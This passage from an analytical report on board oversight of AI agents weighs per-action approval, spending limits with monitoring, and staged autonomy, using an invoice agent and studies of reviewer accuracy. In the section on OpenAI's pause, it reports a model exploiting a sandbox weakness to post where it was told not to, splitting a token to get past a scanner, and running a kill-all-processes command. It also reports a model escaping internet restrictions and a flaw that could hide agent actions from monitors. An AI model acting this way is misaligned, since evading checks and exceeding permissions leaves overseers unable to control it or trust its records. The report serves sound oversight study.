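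Supporters of sign-off reply that a company can hold reviewers responsible only if it gives them enough time, enough information and the power to refuse. The Ryt Bank customer has all three, because she is confirming a single transfer, knows whom she meant to pay, and won't be reprimanded for cancelling. The clerk with 171 payments may never have heard of most of the suppliers. To make the clerk's approval comparable, the company would have to provide the invoices and delivery records, reduce the batch, and let the clerk hold a payment without proving it wrong.

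The rule reported at Amazon would have given the decision to more senior engineers, who are better placed to refuse but may be short of time. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* observes that the company wants more oversight with fewer people. Roytburg puts the job cuts at roughly 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Senior engineers who must check colleagues' work on top of their own may start approving it quickly, and their names would still be on the record.

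A board that accepts this reply should make review capacity part of its condition for approval. If the invoice agent's workload doubles, the hours available for checking should roughly double too, unless the company can show that each case now takes less time. The executive who sets the reviewers' workload should answer for mistakes the reviewers had no realistic chance of catching. This would slow expansion, but supporters of sign-off would accept the delay to get a real check.

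Some work must be done faster than a person can review it. Ted Cowell of the security firm S-RM told the Board Intelligence discussion that his company uses agents against cyber threats, some of which move too fast for people to respond first. A board that required sign-off for those responses would have to give up the agent or let an attack continue while someone read the request.

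## The case for preset limits and monitoring in place of routine approval

Opponents of routine sign-off would accept the finance director's proposal to let the agent make payments under $10,000 without a person approving each one. People would still decide what the agent is for, how much it may spend and when to shut it down.

### Why drop most approvals

An agent can produce more work than people can examine. Telukunta and colleagues explain this with the Law of Requisite Variety, a principle from the 1950s which holds that a controller can keep a system within bounds only if the controller's range of responses matches the range of things that can go wrong. They express it as an inequality in which the variety that human overseers can handle, multiplied by the help they get from tools, must at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. If the invoice agent takes on new currencies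 and types of bill, the company needs more reviewers or better tools. The inequality is hard to apply exactly, because a finance department has no obvious way to count the variety in a month's invoices.

A recorded approval is also weak evidence that anyone used judgement. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most permission requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, and users may simply dislike some plans. But the gap suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about hundreds of small ones. A controller might likewise do more good by examining an agent's payment rules once a month than by approving every batch of payments.

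Frequent approval requests can also lead people to bypass them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a broad class of commands.

Executives made similar complaints at the MIT Sloan CIO Symposium in May 2026. TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?* reports that they thought keeping a human in the loop created a false sense of security. Shadman Zafar, chief executive of the investment firm Vibrant Capital, called it "the French fries of AI governance -- the comfort food" and said companies usually choose it to avoid designing a proper system. He would have people design and verify the boundaries within which AI works. Akira Bell, chief information officer of Mathematica, said employees' ways around the governance rules kept her up at night. These are experienced people's opinions, and the panel offered no measurements of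 how well boundaries work. Another speaker, Lena Smart, asked who owns a decision when something goes wrong, and setting a spending limit does not settle that question.

*The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, warns boards that moving too slowly is one of the biggest risks and that "impractical, resource-heavy governance" should not paralyse a business. But it does not single out human approval, and it also tells boards that agents require significant investment in governance. Its advice therefore supports replacing expensive controls that achieve little, but not cutting all spending on control.

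### What would replace approval

Spending limits are the simplest substitute for routine approval, provided that the payment system enforces them whatever the agent requests. Suppose the system stops unattended payments once they reach $100,000 a day. If staff take three working days to notice a fault, the agent can misspend at most $300,000. The maximum loss is the daily cap multiplied by the days to discovery, so the company can reduce it by lowering the cap or finding faults sooner. Requiring approval alone sets no such maximum, because a careless reviewer can approve a batch of payments of any size.

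Access can have time limits too. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion article by a technology chief at the network vendor Extreme Networks, recommends access that expires and that the company can revoke. If the invoice agent's bank login expired every month, a forgotten agent would no longer be able to make payments after its login expired.

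An isolated environment keeps the agent's mistakes away from working systems. Invoices often arrive as email attachments, and one might contain hidden instructions to pay a different account. The agent could open attachments on a machine that has no internet access or bank login and passes only the supplier number, invoice number and amount to the payment system. The drawback, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is that someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation. Isolation can therefore protect the step where the agent reads invoices, but not the payment itself.

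Automated checks can replace routine human approval. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as reading a file, and a second AI model checks the rest. This model receives the user's requests and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. It first makes a quick check that errs towards blocking, then rechecks any action it flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick check wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and rechecking reduced this to 0.4%. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

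Ordinary rules such as three-way matching can handle most of these checks for invoices. A second model could judge what rules cannot, such as whether "site services, phase 2" is what the company ordered. It would need its own copy of the invoice, because from the agent's request alone it could not tell whether the agent had invented the details. Anthropic's checker similarly cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

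Anthropic, which sells the product it was testing, also compared its automated check with people. During a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers received one permission request showing a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89% of them. The testers worked in a mock environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than a controller handling the company's money.

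Live monitoring can catch problems that get past these checks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's system for its most capable models. Software inspects the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and passes possible problems to automated investigators that examine the whole series of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing used by the activity being monitored. An invoice agent needs something much simpler, such as a program that suspends payments when the number per hour or the total paid to one supplier jumps.

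Staff can also check a random sample of payments afterwards. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because at a rate of 1% a sample that size would be free of errors only about 5% of the time. Sampling is much worse at finding rare fraud. If one of the month's 3,000 payments is fraudulent, a sample of 300 has only a one in ten chance of including it, so staff should also pick out unusual payments to check.

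Finally, the company should test whether it can reverse a payment. It could send a small sum to an account it owns at another bank, ask its own bank to recall the money and time how long that takes. Recovery also depends on who has the money. A regular supplier can deduct an overpayment from its next bill, but a fraudster will empty the account. This is a good reason to limit payments made without approval to established suppliers at known accounts.

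### How this differs from having no oversight

An agent with preset limits and monitoring can look much like an agent without them. TechRadar's article imagines two companies whose agents each repair a network fault at night without telling anyone. In the morning, someone at each company reads the logs and moves on. One agent worked within set boundaries and left a full record of its changes and reasons. The other made three additional changes that were broader than intended and did not appear in its logs.

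A board can tell whether an agent that runs without routine approval will still be supervised by asking who set its limits, who receives the alerts and who can shut it down. If management cannot name these people, it is proposing to run the agent unsupervised. In Zapier's survey, 15% of executives reported that their AI-powered tasks run without human approval, but the published results do not cover whether those tasks have limits or monitoring.

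Evidence from Claude Code suggests that some users who stop approving each action still supervise the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder notes that the increase in interruptions is small, so it may not make up for the approvals these users gave up.

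### OpenAI's pause and return

OpenAI made monitoring a condition for returning one of its own agents to use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which the company had made available for limited internal use. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

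In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model because it detected a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the complete token never appeared in what the scanner checked.

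OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. For example, an invoice agent could get around a payment limit by splitting a large bill into smaller payments.

OpenAI paused access to the model. The company turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and made it easier for users to inspect the model's work. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The user then decides whether to continue.

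To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, although OpenAI gave no percentage. It judged all the missed actions to be low-severity, which seems generous in one case, where the model ran a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine. The command did no damage because it timed out.

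OpenAI then restored limited internal access and said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. Monitoring was a condition of renewed use in this case, but OpenAI judged its own safeguards and did not widen the model's use beyond that limited access. The case is also not an example of board approval. OpenAI wrote that "we" paused and restored access, and neither The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* nor NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* mentions a decision by the board.

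### Where limits and monitoring can fail

Limits do not stop a harmful payment that falls within them. Suppose a dishonest manager orders $4,000 of consultancy from a friend's firm every month and confirms work that nobody did. The order, confirmation and invoice all match, the bank account is on file and the amount is under the cap. Supporters of limits can reply that a controller approving the payment would see the same matching documents, while monitoring orders over several months might reveal the pattern. But a controller may know something that no system records, such as that the consultant retired last spring. With 171 payments to approve, the controller may not have time to use that knowledge.

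A second model may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. If the agent gets 1% of payments wrong and the checker misses a tenth of those errors, 0.1% of payments go out wrong. If the checker misses most of the errors because it makes the same mistakes, the share is closer to 1%. Telukunta and colleagues cite this risk for agents that share an underlying model.

Anthropic reports that its checker, itself a Claude model, missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The sample is small, but it consists of the errors that matter most, because the agent really made them.

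A company can reduce the overlap by using a different model, or fixed rules that draw on separate records. Adding a person may help less than expected. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Careful experts might do much better, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

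Monitoring also has to work quickly enough to prevent harm. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

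The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed training on 1 October. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

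Sometimes the company can slow the action down instead of speeding up the monitor. An invoice agent could submit 171 payments in seconds, long before an alert that takes 30 minutes to arrive. If the payment system held each batch for two hours and released it only after the monitor reported no problem, staff would have time to respond to an alarm without approving every batch. If the monitor broke down, the batch would stay on hold. A two-hour delay rarely matters for a bill due in 30 days, but a company cannot delay its response to a cyberattack this way, so it would have to rely on limits to contain any mistake.

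Many companies may not be ready to replace routine approval with preset limits and monitoring. According to the research firm Omdia, quoted by TechTarget, organisations are struggling to expand their monitoring capabilities as quickly as they adopt AI. A company with 200 invoices a month may find it cheaper to keep a person approving them. One with thousands should first run the monitor alongside human approval, test it with deliberately faulty invoices, and remove the approvals only if it catches them in time.

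## The case for widening an agent's authority in stages

Supporters of staged authority would hold off on accepting the finance director's proposal. They would let the invoice agent release bills under $10,000 by itself only after its record on those bills met a standard the company had written down beforehand, and they would withdraw that power if its work got worse.

TechRadar's *From Black Box to White Box*, an opinion article by the chief information officer of the IT services firm Globant, calls widening an agent's authority in stages "progressive exposure" and compares it to the tiered access that companies already use for financial systems. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes four stages, from agents that only advise to agents that work largely alone within company policy. It argues that each move should depend on the agent's demonstrated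 reliability, not on an assumption that it is ready.

Widening an agent's authority in stages suits boards that spend little time on individual agents. Directors can approve the whole sequence once, including the standard for moving to each stage, and the compliance team can check whether the agent has met each standard.

### Five stages for the invoice agent

The table shows one possible sequence for invoices that match an order and a delivery. A "wrong payment" is a duplicate or one with the wrong supplier, account or amount. The numbers are only examples.

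| Stage | What the agent does | What permits the next stage | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Records how it would handle invoices that staff process themselves | No wrong payment among 300 invoices chosen in advance | Already the lowest stage |
| Draft | Prepares payments, which a clerk checks and enters | Clerks correct at most 2% of 500 drafts | Clerks correct more than 5% in a week |
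| Act after approval | Submits each payment once the controller approves it | No wrong payment proposed in 3,000 cases; controllers catch errors planted as a test | The agent proposes two wrong payments in a month |
| Act below a limit | Pays invoices under $10,000; staff check every payment the next day | No wrong payment in another 3,000 cases, after a 60-day wait for complaints | One wrong payment |
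| Act with sampled review | Pays the same invoices; staff check a random 5% and anything unusual | No further stage; a higher limit needs its own record | One wrong payment in the sample |

The fourth stage gives the agent the authority over small payments shown in the earlier table of permissions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends widening authority for one class of action at a time, with a separate record for each. The agent could then be at the fifth stage for matching invoices and still at the second for invoices without an order. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that teams record each level as an explicit, revisable decision, so that it does not depend on individual habits.

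No single number is enough to justify widening an agent's authority. If a clerk approves 490 of the 500 payments an agent drafts but changes 50 of those first, the approval rate is 98%, but the share approved unchanged is only 88%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against leaving rejected or expired requests out of the total, which makes an agent look better by removing its failures. If the share approved unchanged rises while the company is reversing more payments, reviewers may be letting more mistakes through.

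*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a more formal rule. Weber and Taneja work at Pheo, which develops controls for agents. They divide an agent's output into equal batches and calculate the share of each batch that a person had to correct. The agent qualifies for promotion if that share is below a fixed threshold and lower than it was three batches earlier. If a reliable automatic quality score is available, enough of the batch must pass that too. A person must then authorise the promotion.

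Taken literally, this rule would never promote an agent that needed no corrections from the start, because its correction rate could not fall. A company could fix this by dropping the requirement that the rate fall once it is low enough. Weber and Taneja's small pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per test and an AI model as the judge. It measured the quality of drafts, so it is not evidence that the promotion rule works.

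### How much a clean record proves

The sample of 300 payments in the previous section is one case of a general rule. If an agent handles n independent cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on its true error rate is about 3/n. With a true error rate of p, the chance of n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so this value of p is about 3/n.

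A run of 300 cases without an error supports an error rate below 1%, and a run of 3,000 supports a rate below 0.1%. At a company with 3,000 invoices a month, the first bound still allows an average of 30 wrong payments a month, and the second allows three.

Under the statistical "rule of three", if no errors occur in n cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for surgeons, traces the rule to Hanley's 1983 paper *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* A surgeon should not assume that a technique is safe because the first few patients had no complications. Similarly, Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals, because ten cases cannot rule out an error rate of 25.9%.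 They would base the number of cases on the risk the company accepts, so a company that tolerates errors in 2% of cases would need about 150 clean ones.

The strength of the evidence for widening an agent's authority depends on how many cases the agent has handled, not on how long it has been running. In an example from *Spec-Driven Development*, a team reconsiders how much freedom to give an agent after it has handled routine software updates for a quarter without incident. If it handled 40 updates in that quarter, its true error rate could still be about 7%.

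A single error need not rule out wider authority for the agent, but the company would need a longer record to justify it. With one error in n cases, the upper bound on the error rate is about 4.7/n, so the company would need roughly 475 cases instead of 300 to support a rate below 1%.

The bound can also be mistaken for a forecast. After 300 clean invoices, 1% is near the top of the plausible range, and the true error rate is probably lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using a cautious upper bound in later decisions can have the opposite of the intended effect. For example, a company that budgets for 30 wrong payments a month may keep paying for review it does not need. Winkler and colleagues would use all the available information, which here could include the agent's errors at the observe and draft stages.

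### When the record misleads

The 3/n rule assumes somebody would have noticed every error. If reviewers notice only half the errors, 300 apparently clean cases support an error rate below about 2%, not 1%. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

Some errors also appear late. A supplier may not report a short payment until it reconciles its accounts, and by then the company may have widened the agent's authority. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends linking such outcomes to the original action so that the company stops counting that action as a success.

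An agent's record is also weaker evidence when the mix of cases changes. Suppose an agent has processed 300 invoices without error, but only 15 were in a foreign currency. Those 15 are too few to rule out an error rate of about 18% on foreign invoices, which matters if the company then buys a subsidiary abroad. The 300 invoices also may not be independent tests. If they come from 12 suppliers, and the agent reads each supplier's layout either always correctly or always wrongly, the company has evidence about only 12 layouts.

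A model update makes an agent's clean record less reliable as evidence, because the new model may be better on average and still misread a type of invoice that the old one handled well. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, suggest that an outside body could issue certificates that cap an agent's autonomy. Each certificate would apply to a particular model, set of instructions, set of tools and working environment, so an invoice agent with a new model would need a new certificate. Without such a scheme, the company can test the new model on old invoices whose correct treatment it knows, and again require human approval of the agent's work until the model passes.

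Another problem comes from choosing when to stop counting. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) observes that teams watch a reliability dashboard and release the agent when the number looks good enough, which invalidates a guarantee based on a fixed number of cases. If the company restarts its count after each error and promotes the agent as soon as it reaches 300 clean invoices in a row, an agent that gets 1% of invoices wrong would be promoted after about 1,900 invoices on average, which is less than a month's work. The company should therefore decide in advance which invoices will count, or use a statistical test that stays valid however often someone checks the results.

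### Scale AI's test of a review policy

A company can also test a review policy on past cases before it lets the agent act. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding the cheapest policy that makes the agent and its human reviewers reliable enough together. Scale AI, which developed the method, sells evaluation services and so has a commercial interest in formal tests.

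The researchers tried it on clinical audits. In one type of case, the agent reads an intensive-care patient's record and decides whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and gives its confidence as a percentage. They ran 16 agent systems on the same 750 cases and compared the answers with reference verdicts.

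The review policy is a confidence threshold. The company accepts answers at or above it and sends the others to a person. The percentages need not be accurate, as long as the agent's wrong answers tend to get lower figures than its right ones. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. Raising the threshold usually increases a, but it also sends more cases to people.

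Chatrath and colleagues randomly split the cases into two halves of 375. On the first half, they chose the cheapest threshold whose estimated reliability was at least five percentage points above the target. They then applied that threshold unchanged to the second half. The policy qualified only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability there reached the target.

The five-point margin is there because a threshold that looks best on one set of cases usually does so partly by chance. Across all the systems and targets tested, 95% of policies qualified with the margin and only 46% without it.

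In the main result, two systems that a normal benchmark would rank as equals needed different amounts of human review. Working alone on the first half of the cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to human review and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes. The published figures imply that about 84% of its unreviewed answers were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

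Another system, GLM-5.2, failed the second half of the test. It sent only 10.9% of cases to review, and its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target, but the lower bound was 72.5%, which was below it. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave so few different confidence figures that no threshold short of full review met the target, so all its cases went to a person.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed human reviewers would get 90% of cases right, however hard the cases were, rather than having people review any in this study. Real reviewers might do worse, especially because the policy sends them the cases where the agent is least confident. The assumption also means no policy in the study could exceed 90% reliability.

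The gap between the two systems depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are assumed to be. With reviewers who are right 80% of the time, GPT-5.4 needs review on 68.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 41.6%. With perfect reviewers, the figures fall to 27.2% and 25.6%, so the difference almost disappears. The method can also calculate the minimum reviewer accuracy that a frozen policy requires, which was 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5. A board could make such a minimum part of its condition, because the company can test its reviewers against it.

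The cost model is also simple. It adds the cost of running the agent to a fixed cost for each review, so the cheapest policy is the one with the fewest reviews. In practice, hard cases take longer to review. The basic model also leaves out the cost of wrong answers and treats all mistakes as equally serious, although a company can add a separate limit on severe losses. The main analysis counted an answer as correct even if the agent had made a serious mistake in reaching it. When the researchers counted those cases as failures, the average review rate across all systems and targets rose from 53.0% to 69.8%.

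A 76% target is far below what many businesses would accept. An invoice agent handling 3,000 cases a month could get 720 wrong and still meet it. Higher targets quickly used up the savings, and at 85% every system needed review on more than 90% of cases. Matching an invoice to an order is probably easier than auditing a patient's record, so these percentages are a poor guide to accounts payable, and the procedure is more useful to a finance department than the results.

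Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of work, with review only after the agent had finished. An agent that asks for help halfway through a task would need a different test, because the answer changes what it does next. They also say each result applies only to the version of the agent and the work tested. If only the reliability target or the cost of review changes, the company can recalculate from saved results, but a material change to the model, tools or mix of cases requires new runs.

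*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) applied a stricter standard to questions about financial reports, allowing errors in at most 5% of the answers released without review. One AI component wrote the answers and another scored them, and expert evaluations of selected answers determined which scores were high enough for release. As the evaluations accumulated, the share of questions the AI could handle alone rose from 2.5% to 24.17%, with errors in about 1.2% of the released answers. Simple rules that released answers after consistently high scores either broke the 5% limit or automated at most 1.3% of the questions.

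This is good support for widening an agent's authority as evidence grows, at least on a benchmark. It also suggests the process may stop well short of full autonomy, since people still had to handle about three-quarters of the questions.

### Moving an agent back down

Critics object that the stages only ever reduce oversight. Each time an agent is given more authority, reviewers are freed for other work, and the finance department soon builds the saving into its budget. When an error occurs, the manager who proposed the change has a strong incentive to call it a one-off.

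A company that uses statistical certificates to widen an agent's authority needs a separate rule for taking that authority away. In the method from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, a certificate stays in force once the agent has earned it. In one check of the software, a certified process kept its certificate through 340 consecutive failures. The certificate was still correct as a record that the evidence had once met the standard.

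The best reply to the critics is to set the demotion rules before the first promotion, when nobody has a result to defend. Weber and Taneja require evidence and a person's authorisation to promote an agent, but demote it automatically if its correction rate gets too high or its cases become too unfamiliar. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, also includes automatic demotion when repeated tests or live results get worse, for example after a model upgrade.

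*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a softer rule for an agent system that runs computer networks. If people repeatedly override the agent, this triggers a review that may reduce its authority. Staff may then hesitate to override an agent that their manager wants to keep. A rule based on planted errors and supplier complaints would be harder to influence in this way.

Less oversight also makes it harder to notice when an agent should be demoted. If the invoice agent pays 3,000 small bills a month and staff check a random 5%, they see 150. If its error rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, the sample would contain at least one error in about 78% of months. But even at 0.1%, the sample would contain an error about one month in seven, so the rule in the table would sometimes demote a good agent. Waiting for two errors would avoid nearly all these false alarms, but would miss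 the rise to 1% in more than half of months. Demoting after one error seems better here, because a false alarm only means that staff check every payment for a while.

Demoting an agent works only if someone is available to check its work. If the company has given its controllers other jobs, it will be tempted to waive the demotion rule when the agent fails. The proposal to the board should therefore say who would take over the reviews and how quickly they could start. If nobody can take them over, payments should wait.

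Some actions should never be promoted to a stage with less oversight. Taneja and Weber sort agents' actions into 33 classes and permanently exclude the 13 most severe from promotion. The 3/n rule gives another reason to exclude rare actions. If the company changes 40 suppliers' bank details a year, it would need seven and a half years without an error to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, and the model would change many times before then.

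The board can also set a ceiling that a good record cannot raise. If the ceiling is $10,000, a perfect year of small payments would not let the agent pay a bill of $12,400. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), good evidence can unlock more of the authority that the agent's principal has already declared, but it cannot add to that authority. The agent may not certify its own evidence or approve its own promotion. A company should apply the same restriction to the finance director, who wants the agent to succeed, and have the compliance team or internal auditors confirm the agent's record.

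## Whether human reviewers catch agents' errors

All three views rely on human reviewers, whether to approve payments, handle exceptions or check the record used to justify giving an agent more authority.

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites this argument, along with a point from Ben Green, a critic of policies that require human oversight, that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. Researchers have begun to measure how often people who supervise AI agents miss errors.

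### How a reviewer can approve an error

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It arises partly because the agent presents a finished answer before the reviewer has formed an opinion. A controller who sees an invoice marked "matched" starts from that verdict and looks for reasons to agree, whereas a clerk comparing the documents from scratch might notice that only half the goods arrived.

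Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from approving many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Mitchell and colleagues explain that people make routine decisions quickly and automatically, and do not easily switch to deliberate reasoning mid-task. A reviewer therefore gives the one bad payment in a batch the same quick look as the 170 good ones.

Errors are also rare, so checking seldom finds one. An agent that is right 98% of the time gives the reviewer 49 correct invoices for every wrong one. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.2%, the reviewer sees 499 correct invoices for every wrong one and has even less reason to look closely.

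Attentive reviewers sometimes lack the fact that would reveal a mistake. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used an agent to work out whether a family would save money with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and residency affects the price. Only two people noticed the assumption, one because the software prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

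Time pressure makes reviewers check what is already on the screen and skip anything that requires opening another system. The clerk in the earlier example, who had ten minutes to approve 171 payments, had three and a half seconds for each. That is enough time to see that the amount looks normal, but not to find the delivery record.

A reviewer who doubts a payment is more likely to approve it if she fears causing a delay. The supplier and the purchasing manager may complain the same day if she holds a correct payment, but if she approves a wrong one, she may not hear about it for months, or ever.

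### What review leaves behind

Suppose an agent gets 2% of invoices wrong and reviewers catch and fix 60% of those errors. The residual error, the share of invoices still wrong after review, is 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. In a month with 3,000 invoices, the agent makes 60 errors, reviewers fix 36 and 24 remain.

If the reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, 48 of the 3,000 invoices (1.6%) are still wrong after review, even though the company has a recorded human decision for every invoice.

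Reviewers can also reject invoices that were right. If they reject 5% of the 2,940 correct ones, they send back 147. Most of these rejections only delay a payment, but in some cases the reviewer may "correct" a figure that was already right. With e as the agent's error rate, s as the share of errors that reviewers catch, f as the share of correct cases they reject and w as the share of those rejected cases that end up wrong, the residual error is

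e × (1 − s) + (1 − e) × f × w

The table assumes that w is 20%, which is only an example.

| Errors caught | Correct invoices rejected | Residual error | Wrong invoices left out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 0.8% | 24 |
| 20% | None | 1.6% | 48 |
| 60% | 5% | 1.8% | 53 |
| 20% | 5% | 2.6% | 77 |

In the last row, the company would do better with no review at all, because the agent alone made only 60 errors.

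Unfounded rejections do damage even if none of them introduces an error. If reviewers catch 60% of errors and reject 5% of correct invoices, only 36 of their 183 rejections are justified. If the share of errors they catch falls to 20%, only 12 of 159 are justified. Colleagues who keep finding nothing wrong with returned invoices will start to treat rejections as a nuisance, which gives reviewers another reason to approve.

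### What experiments have found

In *Looks Fine to Me*, the most detailed recent experiment on missed errors, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two, meaning it passed the check but broke a written requirement. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

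Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore learns little about whether code is correct by asking reviewers how confident they are.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The type of error mattered more than skill, with success rates from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so a single catch rate for reviewers hides large differences between errors and between reviewers.

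People who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not. They may have spent some of the extra time repairing the code after noticing the problem. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. Software that counts clicks and keystrokes could easily rate a reviewer as careful when they are only busy.

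In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge whether an agent's completed answers to research questions were right. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer. The published figures imply that they caught 26 of the 48 wrong answers, or 54%, and rejected only two of the 48 correct ones.

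The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, described earlier, did much worse, refusing only 13.6% of dangerous commands. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue among people reviewing an agent's actions. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have clicked through them faster from the start.

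These three results are hard to compare, but the differences make sense. People did best when their only job was to find errors and half the answers were wrong, and worst when a single bad request interrupted other work. A controller approving batches of mostly correct payments is closer to the second situation, though she may be more careful because the money and the job are real. If an agent had a 2% error rate, her review would reduce it to 1.2% if she matched the programmers' 39%, or to 1.7% if she matched the testers.

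People who review one kind of work carefully may also approve another with little scrutiny. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without close review. In accounts payable, the equivalent would be a controller who studies the monthly accounts line by line but approves payment runs without reading them.

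Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than the others. This does not prove that warnings make developers less careful, since heavy users may hear about more incidents. The answers are self-reported and come from volunteers, so they are a poor guide to how common the habit is among developers in general.

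Evidence from ordinary work is scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. Anthropic provides some data from real coding sessions that its safety software had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This shows that some of these actions got past a human approver outside the laboratory, but not how often approvals fail overall, because an AI model graded the harm and flagged sessions are unusual by definition.

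### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

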